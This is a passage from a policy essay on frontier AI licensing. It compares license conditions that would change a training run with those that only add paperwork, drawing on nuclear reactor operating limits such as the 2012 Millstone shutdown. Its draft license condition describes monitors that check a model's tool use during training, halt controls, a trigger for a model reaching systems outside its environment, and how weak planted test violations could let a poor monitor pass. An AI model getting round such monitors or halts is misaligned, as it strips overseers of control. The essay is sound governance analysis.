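# Which frontier AI license conditions would change a training run, and which only add paperwork

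## What a license condition is and how to tell whether it binds

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A power company needs one to run a nuclear reactor, and a drug company needs a similar approval before it can sell a new medicine. License conditions are the requirements the holder must meet to get or keep that permission. Since 2023, researchers, US senators and some companies, including Microsoft, have proposed licensing frontier AI. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. US law does not yet require a license to train such a model.

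Proposed license conditions differ widely in their effects. One might require a developer to write a risk assessment before training, while another might require it to pause halfway through until an outside tester approves. The developer could write the assessment with a few weeks of staff time and then train exactly the model it had planned, but the pause could delay training by months. In less obvious cases, telling whether a condition would change the training run or only add paperwork takes some knowledge of how a run works and what a developer stands to lose by breaking the rules.

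### How a training run works

A model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other material, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is largely unrefined.

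Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller sets of examples from one domain. In reinforcement learning, they give it tasks, such as math or programming problems, score the results, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and testing until the model performs as they want. Pretraining and post-training together make up the training run.

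During a training run, developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, partly to recover from failures. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that runs routinely fail partway and have to restart from an earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints also let a developer pause a run without losing the training already done, though it loses time and has to find other work for its expensive chips.

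A developer's employees usually use a new model before the public does, including for AI research, and this internal use can begin well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. So a developer makes at least five decisions that a license condition could alter. The examples beside them here are hypothetical.

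| Decision | A condition that would reach it |
|---|---|
| Whether to start | No run begins until a regulator approves the plan |
| How much compute to use | A cap on the total number of operations |
| Which data and methods to use | No training on dangerous biological data; no running of model-written code outside an isolated environment |
| Whether to continue past a checkpoint | The run stops at set points until the model passes a test |
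| Whether to use the model internally | No staff or research use before an evaluation |

Developers do sometimes change these decisions for safety. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones. Its new monitoring took extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). The company wrote that the security work alone brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." No license required these steps, but they give some idea of how much a binding condition could delay a run and add to its cost.

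### What a license can attach to

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They first argued that fines punish a developer after it has broken the rules, whereas a license lets the government check beforehand. They then distinguished a license to deploy a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop one at all.

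Licensing could cover development as well as release because thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before release. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and may never sell some models because they would rather use them and sell what they produce. As precedents, Anderljung and colleagues pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, and to laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens, which must register, go through security assessments and admit inspectors.

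"Frontier AI Regulation" says that licensing suits only the highest-risk activities and could have been excessive for the models of 2023. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible at that point. They also told readers to view the paper with healthy suspicion because some of its co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

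A license does not have to apply to the training run itself. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) gives an example in which Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of them, and later for a deployment license to offer the model to customers. Smith also describes a single license that the developer gets before any work begins, with conditions that apply throughout, and a deployment license whose conditions cover how the developer trained the model.

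The backward-looking version is appealing because the regulator only has to decide once, at the end. It can still shape the training run, because a developer that expects a refusal will train differently from the start. But it doesn't constrain a developer that never applies, such as a company that keeps its best model in-house to speed up its own research and so doesn't need permission to sell it.

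In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the popular comparison between AI regulation and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test before it takes some further step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. For AI, they suggest, the step that needs approval might be a large training run, certain modifications after pretraining, or operating a large data center.

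Carpenter and Ezell worried that AI has no equivalent of a drug's molecule, which stays the same during review. A model can change whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and it is hard to say when the altered model counts as a new one. They thought the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet, mostly because the rules would be hard to enforce and the field lacked well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They expected that experience with lighter rules could change this.

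Regulators can set rules for the company instead of for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this entity-based approach, and their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models do, and some dangers aren't tied to a particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method or a badly vetted employee sabotaging the safety systems. Banks and insurers already follow rules of this kind.

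That seems a good way to decide who should be covered, but Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what a covered company must do. A license will change a training run only if at least one of its conditions is about training runs.

Conditions also differ in when they apply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested risk assessments before a new run begins. Smith wanted evaluations at regular intervals during training, before deployment and afterward. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Two months later, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes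 relative to people.

### Compute thresholds

A condition that applies before training has to identify the runs it covers when there is no model to test yet. Lawmakers have mostly used compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 applied to runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recounts, and it mainly required developers to report.

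There were good reasons for the choice. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which regulators can track. Regulators can also guess roughly how capable the next model will be from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's performance and the data and compute used to train it. A high threshold also keeps the burden on a few rich companies.

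*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Activity above a strict threshold is illegal, while activity above a regulated threshold needs a license or monitoring. Of the eight proposals for international agreements it surveys, four give numbers. Those led by Miotti and by Aguirre would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and regulate those above 10^25. One led by Scher sets both thresholds a thousand times lower, with a ban above 10^24 and regulation from 10^22. A strict threshold, if enforced, changes the plans of any developer that wanted a larger run. Whether a regulated threshold does so depends on what the license requires.

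Compute is also a proxy, and it has become a less reliable one. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when lawmakers first picked these thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent and expected its share to grow. Small models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, were beating much larger ones at math and programming while probably staying well under the usual thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used at inference have both become more important. Yet none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches any duty to inference.

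Even counting training compute is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether work repeated after a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint should count twice, and whether the total should include the compute that another model used to generate the training data. They expect companies to have an incentive to answer in whatever way keeps a model just below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a run at today's frontier will be one-sixteenth the size of the largest runs in two years, and a fixed threshold will cover many models it was not meant to cover. The paper also found that no existing regime can independently check, by technical means, the compute that developers report.

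### A test for whether a condition binds

Suppose a developer has a plan for its next run, the one it would follow if there were no license. A condition binds when that plan falls outside what the condition allows and the developer expects a violation to cost more than compliance. The comparison of costs fits on one line:

p × F + q × L > C

Here p is the developer's own estimate of the chance that the regulator catches the violation and imposes a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. The chance that someone forces the run to stop is q, and L is the developer's loss if that happens. C is the cost of complying, whether by delay or redesign.

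Suppose a developer wants to do six months of reinforcement learning without a break (all numbers here are invented). Its license requires it to stop after three months until an outside evaluator has tested the model for dangerous hacking skills. The stop would last three months and cost $300 million in idle chips and late sales. The fine for ignoring the condition is $20 million, the developer thinks there is an even chance of having to pay it, and nobody has the power to halt the run. The expected cost of a violation is then 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. Since this is far less than $300 million, the developer treats the fine as a fee and trains straight through. It would do so even if it were certain to pay the full $20 million.

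The result changes if the regulator can also halt the run. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a halt at one in four and thinks a halt would lose it $2 billion. That adds $500 million to the left side, bringing it to $510 million, and the condition binds. It would bind at any estimated chance of a halt above 14.5 percent. With fines alone, at even odds, the fine would have to exceed $600 million for the condition to bind.

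If the license instead required the developer only to file a description of its own hacking tests by the third month, which costs $1 million in staff time, the developer would file on time and train as planned. The condition wouldn't bind, despite full compliance, because it allows the original plan. High compliance rates are therefore poor evidence that a rule has any effect. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 raise the same issue.

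Whether a condition binds also depends on the developer. A rule requiring a two-week pause in reinforcement learning would not have changed OpenAI's plans in the summer of 2026, because OpenAI paused anyway, but it might have bound a rival that had not planned to pause. C also varies, because a delay harms a developer less when all its competitors share it.

A developer can also avoid a condition lawfully, by training just below the compute threshold or in a country with looser rules. C should therefore be the cost of the cheapest lawful plan, which may be one of these. If it is, the condition has changed the run, so it binds, but it may have done little for safety. New methods for spreading training across scattered hardware, the subject of *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, could lower p for a developer willing to break the law, because scattered hardware is harder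 to spot than a large data center.

The inequality is crude, since executives may obey a rule because it is the law, or because they fear prison or disgrace more than a fine. F can include those fears, but nobody can put a number on them with much confidence.

### Four questions to ask of any condition

In practice nobody outside a company knows its p, q, L or C. Four questions get at them indirectly.

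1. Does the condition require a fact or a document? "Outsiders cannot get at the weights" is a fact about the world, and a developer whose security falls short has to do something about it. "The developer has a security plan" is a document, and a documentary condition can leave the preferred plan untouched.
2. Who judges whether the developer has met it? It might be the developer, an auditor whom the developer pays, or a regulator with its own experts. A lenient or ignorant judge drives p and q toward zero. Carpenter and Ezell give a sense of the gap here: US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and nothing comparable existed for AI.
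3. What happens if nobody acts? Under some rules the run continues until an official stops it. Under others it stays stopped until an official lets it go on, or has to stop by itself when the developer misses a requirement. An overworked agency makes the run-until-stopped kind weak and the stopped-until-approved kind slow.
4. What does a violation cost? A fine may be small beside the value of a few months' lead. Losing the run, or the license, usually isn't.

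The sample conditions in Anderljung and colleagues show how much the conditions within one license can differ. They suggested that developers should have enough security to protect their models from theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and carry out a risk assessment before each new run. The security condition requires actual protection, so a developer with weak defenses could not honestly claim to meet it. The registers are only documents, and so is the risk assessment, at least as described, because a developer could report serious risks and still start the run. If a regulator had to read the assessment and approve the run, the answers to the second and third questions would change, and the assessment could hold up the whole project. The effect of OpenAI's call for safety documentation before a run continues depends on the same details.

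### When paperwork changes a run anyway

A condition that only requires documents can still change a training run. Scholars of regulation use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that make a firm study its own risks and write a plan for them, without dictating what the plan must contain. The hope is that the firm will find risks it can't ignore. For example, an engineer who has to sign a risk assessment may run a test that would otherwise have been skipped, and a bad result can lead the firm to change the run.

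The 2026 pause at OpenAI looks a bit like this. The company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. Without a written threshold, OpenAI might have had no determination to make. But the framework was the company's own policy, and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face gave OpenAI another reason to act at the same time, so it's difficult to say how much effect the framework had.

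Carpenter and Ezell describe a more dependable way for paperwork to change behavior, which relies on the regulator's power to veto a product. In the mathematical models of approval regulation they review, the regulator sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A drug company also behaves well now in the hope of faster approvals for its future products. AI developers release new models often, so the same incentive could work on them. But the mathematical models assume a regulator that can refuse approval, so they give little support to a filing requirement when nobody reviews the filings.

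Paperwork can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if strict rules apply only to models with known dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to investigate those properties or disclose what they find. The public relies heavily on developers for such information, so this would do more harm than good. A duty to test avoids the problem better if it applies to every developer above a certain size, regardless of the test results.

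Drug regulation offers some evidence of what happens to promised studies once the regulator no longer has a veto. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will do further research after the drug goes on sale. According to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, for new drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments five years later and had submitted another 8 for review. Some of the remaining 51 may have needed more time. But these companies complete large, expensive trials before approval, when they can't sell the drug without them.

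## Operating limits in nuclear reactor licenses

A nuclear reactor's owner has less room to delay than a drug company that has promised further studies, because a reactor license sets limits that apply whenever the plant is running. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, attaches technical specifications to each operating license. These list the temperatures, pressures and working equipment the plant needs, as well as what the operators must do, and how soon, if a requirement isn't met. Often the operators must shut the reactor down without waiting for an official to order it, which makes the condition self-executing.

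### What goes into the technical specifications

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, governs operating limits in reactor licenses. A license applicant drafts its own technical specifications and summarizes the reasons for them. The specifications must be derived from the plant's safety analysis report, which covers how the plant would behave in various accidents. For an operating reactor, the rule requires six kinds of content.

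Safety limits cap the variables, such as pressure, that could damage the physical barriers holding in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a limit, the owner must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for the Commission to authorize a restart. A limit can be taken directly from the safety analysis. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives the example of an analysis that assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which is then set as the limit.

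Limiting safety system settings are the trip points of automatic protective devices. The owner must set them so that the device corrects the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires. When one is not met, the owner must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the technical specifications permit.

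Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is within its limits. Design features include construction materials and the arrangement of parts. Administrative controls cover staffing, procedures, recordkeeping, audits and reports.

| Category | Machine or paper? | What follows if the owner falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Machine | Shutdown, and no restart without the Commission's authorization |
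| Limiting safety system settings | Machine | If the automatic system doesn't work, "appropriate action," which may include shutdown |
| Limiting conditions for operation | Machine | Repair or another permitted remedy within a set time, otherwise shutdown |
| Surveillance requirements | Both | A failed test can show that a limiting condition is unmet, which starts the clock |
| Design features | Machine | A breach of the license, with no automatic shutdown in the rule |
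| Administrative controls | Mostly paper | A breach of the license, with no automatic shutdown in the rule |

The machine limits also create paperwork, because the owner has to report many of these events to the NRC. The surveillance requirements are the most interesting row for AI licensing, because a bad test result is not just recorded but leads to a repair deadline and then a shutdown.

The NRC also had to decide which equipment deserved this treatment. In a policy statement of 1993, which it wrote into the regulation two years later, it set four criteria. An item needs a limiting condition if it fits any of them:

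- It is an instrument that warns the control room of serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's cooling water.
- It is a starting assumption of the accident analysis, such as a temperature.
- It is part of the main means of coping with an accident.
- Operating experience or a risk assessment has shown that it matters to public health and safety.

Owners could move other items into documents that are easier to change. According to the NRC's manual, they moved requirements for fire suppression systems and, at some plants, restrictions on heating up and cooling down the reactor. Many owners now keep such items in a separate requirements manual, which they can revise through their own controlled process without an NRC-approved amendment. This makes the items still in the license easier to take seriously, but it also gives owners control over requirements that the license used to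 fix.

### One limit, step by step

*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains the limit on accumulators in Westinghouse-designed reactors. An accumulator is a tank of water under nitrogen pressure. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the gas pushes the tank's water into the reactor, giving other emergency systems time to start.

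The license requires four available accumulator tanks whenever the reactor is running, and after shutdown while it is still hot and above 1,000 pounds per square inch. Each tank needs an open isolation valve, 7,853 to 8,171 gallons of water, and nitrogen at 385 to 481 pounds per square inch. The water must contain 1,900 to 2,100 parts per million of boron, which helps stop the nuclear chain reaction. Operators check the valves and water level at least every 12 hours, and the boron at least every 31 days.

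Suppose an operator finds one valve closed at noon on Monday and the crew can't open it. They have 24 hours to fix it. If it is still closed at noon on Tuesday, they must shut the reactor down by 6 p.m. and bring the pressure below 1,000 pounds per square inch by midnight. If the boron were the only fault, they would have 72 hours to fix it. If two tanks were unavailable, they would have no separate repair period and would have to shut the reactor down within seven hours.

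The license requires four tanks even though three can cool the reactor. A companion document, the "bases," explains that the accident analysis assumes the fourth tank's water pours out through the broken pipe. So while one tank is out of service, the plant lacks the protection the analysis requires, and the license allows this for a day. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) describes such repair periods as a "temporary relaxation" of the principle that a safety system should still work after any single failure. Lochbaum reads the different deadlines as a rough ranking of how much each fault matters.

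That 1980 letter also covered two kinds of failure that a limit might miss. An item counts as operable only if its power supply, cooling, instruments and other support systems can do their jobs too, so an owner can't count a pump that has no electricity. And because nobody can list every combination of failures, the letter included a default for pressurized-water reactors like Westinghouse's. When a failure goes beyond what the specifications address, the reactor must reach hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 and cold shutdown within the following 30. In hot standby the chain reaction has stopped but the water is still very hot, and by cold shutdown it has cooled to about 200°F.

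The NRC's *Operability Guidance* explains that the owner's staff decide whether equipment is operable and NRC inspectors review those decisions. A long gap between tests can matter more than a short repair deadline. In Lochbaum's example, the boron could be wrong for weeks before the 72-hour repair deadline started to run.

Such deadlines can change what a plant does without shutting it down. The Day's *Millstone maintenance completed in time to avoid shutdown* describes how Unit 3 at the Millstone plant in Connecticut came within an hour of a mandatory shutdown because staff had not replaced seals in 12 pressure transmitters on schedule. They finished the repairs in time, and the reactor kept running.

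Such near misses don't appear in counts of shutdowns. The most accessible count is of scrams, in which a reactor stops suddenly. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 774 in the United States since 2011, of which 460 were automatic and 314 were started by operators. Shutdowns under a limiting condition are different, because they are often controlled and take several hours. Owners report these shutdowns to the NRC under a separate category, which NRC staff proposed to keep when they recommended dropping several other kinds of event report.

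### Millstone Unit 2, August 2012

The Millstone plant takes its cooling water from Long Island Sound, known in the license as its "ultimate heat sink." It needs the water in normal operation and would need it even more after an accident. The NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant set out the rule for Unit 2 in an email to agency colleagues, *Millstone U2 Ultimate Heat Sink Temperature Potential Licensing Actions* (Ambrosini, 2012). Once the water passed 75°F, operators had to check every hour that the 24-hour average was no higher than 75°F. If the average passed 75°F, or the temperature passed 77°F, they had six hours to reach hot standby and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

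July 2012 was the hottest July on record in the contiguous United States, and the Sound was unusually warm. Dominion, the plant's owner, had already asked the NRC to let it average several water temperature readings when the water was evenly mixed, instead of using the highest valid reading. As the temperature rose, Dominion asked the agency to treat the request as an emergency.

The NRC agreed on August 10. The amendment, which Kim (2012) sent to Dominion in *Millstone Power Station Unit 2*, left the limits of 75 and 77 degrees unchanged. That morning the 24-hour average was 74.25 degrees by the old method and 73.97 by the new one. The agency could skip prior notice and a hearing because delay would have shut the plant and it judged that the change posed no significant hazard. Its rules do not allow this if the owner created the emergency by applying late.

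The extra margin didn't last long. *Millstone Unit 2 UHS* (Ambrosini, 2012) records that the water passed 74.9 degrees, the working limit Dominion used to allow for instrument error, at 9:30 p.m. on August 11. Operators began shutting down at 12:44 a.m. At 2:55 a.m. the water had cooled enough for them to halt the shutdown, and they held the reactor at about 65 percent power. At 8:30 a.m. the average water temperature was back up to 74.94 degrees and the six-hour clock restarted. This time they decided to continue the shutdown even if the water cooled, partly to spare the staff another reversal. They reached hot standby at 1:46 p.m., 44 minutes before the deadline.

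None of this required an order from an official. By the time NRC inspectors reported to the control room at 3 a.m. on August 12, the operators had already started and halted one shutdown.

Millstone 2, an 880-megawatt unit, stayed idle until August 24 and reached full power the next day, according to CT Mirror. The shutdown lost about 250,000 megawatt-hours of output, enough to explain why Dominion tried so hard to avoid it. The Day's *Millstone 2 may now use warmer cooling water* reports that no US nuclear plant had previously had to shut down because of rising water temperatures.

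The license required only part of the shutdown. By August 16 the water at Unit 2 was at 73.25 degrees, below the limit. A plant shut down under a limiting condition doesn't need the Commission's authorization to restart, so Dominion could have restarted as far as this limit was concerned. It waited to avoid restarting and then crossing the limit again. *Millstone UHS Current Status* (Ambrosini and Kim, 2012) described two options, waiting until September 10 or restarting after three days at or below 73 degrees with a favorable ten-day forecast. Dominion was leaning toward the earlier restart.

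The threat of a fine seems a poor explanation for Dominion's compliance. An NRC analysis from the 1980s put the cost of a lost day at $300,000. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* shows that the agency proposed fines totaling $188,000 across 14 cases in all of 2024. In the inequality p × F + q × L > C, F is small, but p is high because the NRC has inspectors at the plant and the temperature is easy to check. L is very large because the agency can order a shutdown and revoke the reactor's license.

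### How the limits gave way

The 75-degree limit lasted less than two years after the shutdown. In 2013 Dominion applied to raise it to 80 degrees at both operating units, and the NRC approved the change for Unit 2 in April 2014 and for Unit 3 that July. The Day reports that the only physical change was a set of more sensitive thermometers. Dominion won approval with a new analysis and did not have to find colder water by extending an intake channel, which was a known option.

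The regulator was partly giving in, but the old limit also seems to have had some slack. Ambrosini (2012), in *UHS basis info*, noted during the shutdown that the plant's accident analysis already started from 77 degrees, so the 75-degree average limit looked conservative. She added that engineers still had to check details, such as whether heat exchangers with plugged tubes would work adequately at the higher temperature.

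The review for Unit 3 covered the cooled equipment piece by piece, as shown in the safety evaluation enclosed with *Millstone Power Station, Unit No. 3* (Thadani, 2014). Each emergency diesel generator would need at least 1,444 gallons of 80-degree water a minute, and the model of the pipes predicted 1,713. One group of ventilation units had needed 75 gallons a minute and would now need 122, with 129 available. NRC staff asked Dominion how well the predicted flows matched measured ones, and Dominion answered that the measured flows were higher in every test. The new limit was stricter in one respect, because it removed the averaging and 12-hour monitoring period that the old wording had allowed, so the six hours start as soon as the water exceeds 80 degrees.

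An owner can also ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the agency's staff agree to let a plant temporarily depart from a limit in its technical specifications, for instance when compliance would force an unnecessary shutdown. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* restricts this to unanticipated, temporary cases. Dominion considered asking for a notice in August 2012. Ambrosini thought the case was unclear because Dominion had not finished an analysis showing that warmer water was safe, and headquarters staff were unenthusiastic about an exemption that might last 60 days.

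Four days into the shutdown, leniency looked more likely because Unit 3 was still running, and losing both units would have significantly affected the regional electricity grid. Dominion was preparing a request for discretion at Unit 3 and, as an alternative, a temporary limit of 77 degrees for four to eight weeks. It ended up needing neither, but the plan suggests that a limit is hardest to enforce when the public would suffer from the shutdown. Stopping a training run wouldn't cut off anyone's power, although a developer could still tell the regulator that the country was losing ground to a foreign rival.

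The time allowed for repairs has also grown. Under the default rule, operators had one hour to prepare before starting to shut down. The NRC's *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006) proposed replacing that hour with 4 to 72 hours for particular systems at one family of reactors. For example, if both high-pressure emergency injection systems failed, the crew would have 4 hours to restore one, compared with 24 hours for the low-pressure systems. A separate program lets owners calculate some repair times from their own plant's risk model, up to 30 days.

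The industry had an obvious financial interest in these changes, but there was also a safety argument for them. Shutting down a reactor disturbs it and may require the equipment that is broken. The NRC's *Issue 59* examined this problem after the McGuire plant lost its high-pressure injection in 1982. It considered a hypothetical reactor whose two backup water systems had both failed, and compared shutting down at once with running for a day while operators made repairs. In either case the main danger was losing feedwater, the normal water supply, while the backups were out.

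The analysts assumed a 0.0025 chance that shutting down would itself cause a loss of feedwater. At power, such losses occurred 0.58 times a year, so the chance during one day was 0.58 ÷ 365, or about 0.0016. The resulting core-melt frequency was 3.5 in a million per reactor-year for shutting down and 2.2 in a million for continuing to operate during a one-day repair. (A later correction divided both by 30, which doesn't affect the comparison.) With a two-day repair, the figure for continuing rose to 4.3 in a million, making shutdown safer. The two risks are equal when the repair takes a little over a day and a half.

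These numbers are shaky and, according to the analysis, depend heavily on its assumptions. They are still a fair reason not to treat shutdown as safe by definition. The NRC relied largely on a rule that lets operators use their own judgment to depart from the technical specifications in an emergency, rather than trying to write a better rule for every situation.

The limits have moved in both directions. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, complained in a 2008 draft list, *Appendix A Examples*, that the NRC had approved a relaxation in 2006 and then stopped accepting it. The relaxation changed how far a plant had to shut down, and two plants had already adopted it. By 2013, the NRC's training manual again described approved changes that let plants stay hot instead of cooling down fully.

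As of July 9, 2026, Section 50.36 had not been amended since December 2024. President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale (Executive Order 14300), so the section may change.

### A draft operating limit for a training run

A similar condition for AI could apply to the equipment that monitors a training run. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use other software tools, and a monitoring system can check what it does with them. The draft below follows the NRC's current three-column layout, with invented deadlines that only show how the parts would fit together.

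Whenever a covered run is updating a model's weights, a main monitor and a backup must each be able to check every action the model takes with tools, and the halt control must work.

| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A. One monitor is down | Restore it | 72 hours |
| B. Both monitors are down | Cut off the model's tools and restore one monitor | 15 minutes for the tools, 4 hours for the monitor |
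| C. The halt control fails a test | Repair it | 4 hours |
| D. The developer misses a deadline under A, B or C | Save a checkpoint and halt the run | The next checkpoint or 2 hours, whichever is sooner |
| E. The model gains access to a system outside its permitted environment | Halt the run, and restart only with the regulator's authorization | Immediately |

Every 12 hours, the developer plants a fake violation and confirms that both monitors flag it. It also tests the halt control every 30 days.

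Condition E works like a reactor's safety limit, and the others like limiting conditions for operation. After a halt under D, the developer could restart on its own once the equipment worked again. Without the two-hour cap, a developer could delay the halt by saving checkpoints less often. The license should borrow from the NRC's 1980 letter and count a monitor as working only if its network connection and power supply work and someone is available to respond to its alerts.

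Much of the condition's effect would probably come before the run starts, as the developer tries to avoid idle time. Suppose an idle cluster costs $5 million a day, and a developer with only one reliable monitor expects outages to cause ten idle days, for a total of $50 million. If making the backup reliable costs $15 million and cuts the expected idle time to one day, the total falls to $20 million, so the developer pays for the backup. The run might then finish without halting, even though the condition changed how the developer set it up. OpenAI might have less to change because it already has a central system for halting jobs.

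The planted violations are the weak spot, because a developer that chose its own could make them easy to catch, and a poor monitor would then pass the check every 12 hours. The regulator, or an evaluator it trusts, would have to design them and keep them secret. Reactor owners have less room to make their checks easy, since a thermometer that reads three degrees low is wrong by a standard everyone accepts.

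### What training lacks

NRC staff could judge Dominion's request for an 80-degree limit because engineers know how much heat a diesel generator gives off and how much of it a given flow of water will remove. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a training run. There is no accepted method for calculating how much more likely a disaster becomes if a monitor checks 95 percent of a model's actions instead of all of them, and there is no accident analysis from which to derive a limit on the model's abilities.

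This matters even more when a developer asks for a change. When Dominion wanted leniency in August 2012, the missing analysis counted against it, and when it wanted a higher limit in 2013, it had to produce one. A regulator of AI training would have no comparable analysis to ask for. If a developer said that four hours was too short and 24 would be just as safe, the regulator could not check the claim. The outcome might depend mostly on which side was more stubborn, and developers would have more money and technical staff for the argument.

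That is a serious objection to numerical limits on the model itself, but a weaker one to the draft above. An inspector can check whether a monitor is running without a theory of how AI causes disasters. Reactor repair deadlines have also never been as exact as limits on water temperature. The NRC was prepared to extend a one-hour limit to as much as 72 hours for some systems, and its own estimate of when to shut down changed between a one-day and a two-day repair. The regulation also allows a limiting condition to be based on operating experience, so an AI regulator could begin with rough deadlines and revise them as it learned from failures. Early reactors' technical specifications varied widely from plant to plant, and the NRC began to standardize them only in the 1970s.

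A strict rule is in one respect easier to defend for training than for reactors. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the shutdown can set off the accident it was meant to prevent. A training run that has saved its weights can usually sit idle without comparable danger, so safety is a weaker reason to allow long repair times. But although shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, halting a training run leaves a finished checkpoint that employees can copy and use, so the draft would need another line covering internal use during a halt.

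## Ordering a licensed reactor to shut down

Limiting conditions for operation cover only problems that someone foresaw and can measure. For other problems, the NRC has to decide to stop a reactor, usually over the owner's objections. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania a week after receiving a tip. In 2001 its staff drafted a similar order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then agreed to let the reactor run for seven more weeks. When the owner later looked inside, it found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid.

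### The legal powers and the burden of proof

The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a license. After a revocation, the owner needs a new license to operate again. The Atomic Energy Act allows revocation for a material false statement (govinfo, *Revocation of licenses*). Under the NRC's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*, the agency can use any of the three powers if a report or inspection reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the original license. FindLaw's text of the same rule also lists breaking a regulation, an order or a term of the license as a ground. Under another rule, the NRC can make an owner answer questions under oath to help it decide whether to act.

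*§ 2.202 Orders*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. An NRC order has to allege violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts sufficient to justify it. The owner normally has 20 days to answer and can demand a hearing. But if public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful, the NRC can make the order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterward.

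An owner that wants to block an immediate order has to produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The NRC's staff then have to persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes a licensing board's definition of that standard: reliable, probative and substantial evidence, but not necessarily a preponderance, so the staff don't have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. The presiding officer generally rules within 15 days and can't put the order on hold in the meantime. These rules favor the NRC, so weak legal powers don't explain why it seldom stops a reactor.

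### Peach Bottom, 1987

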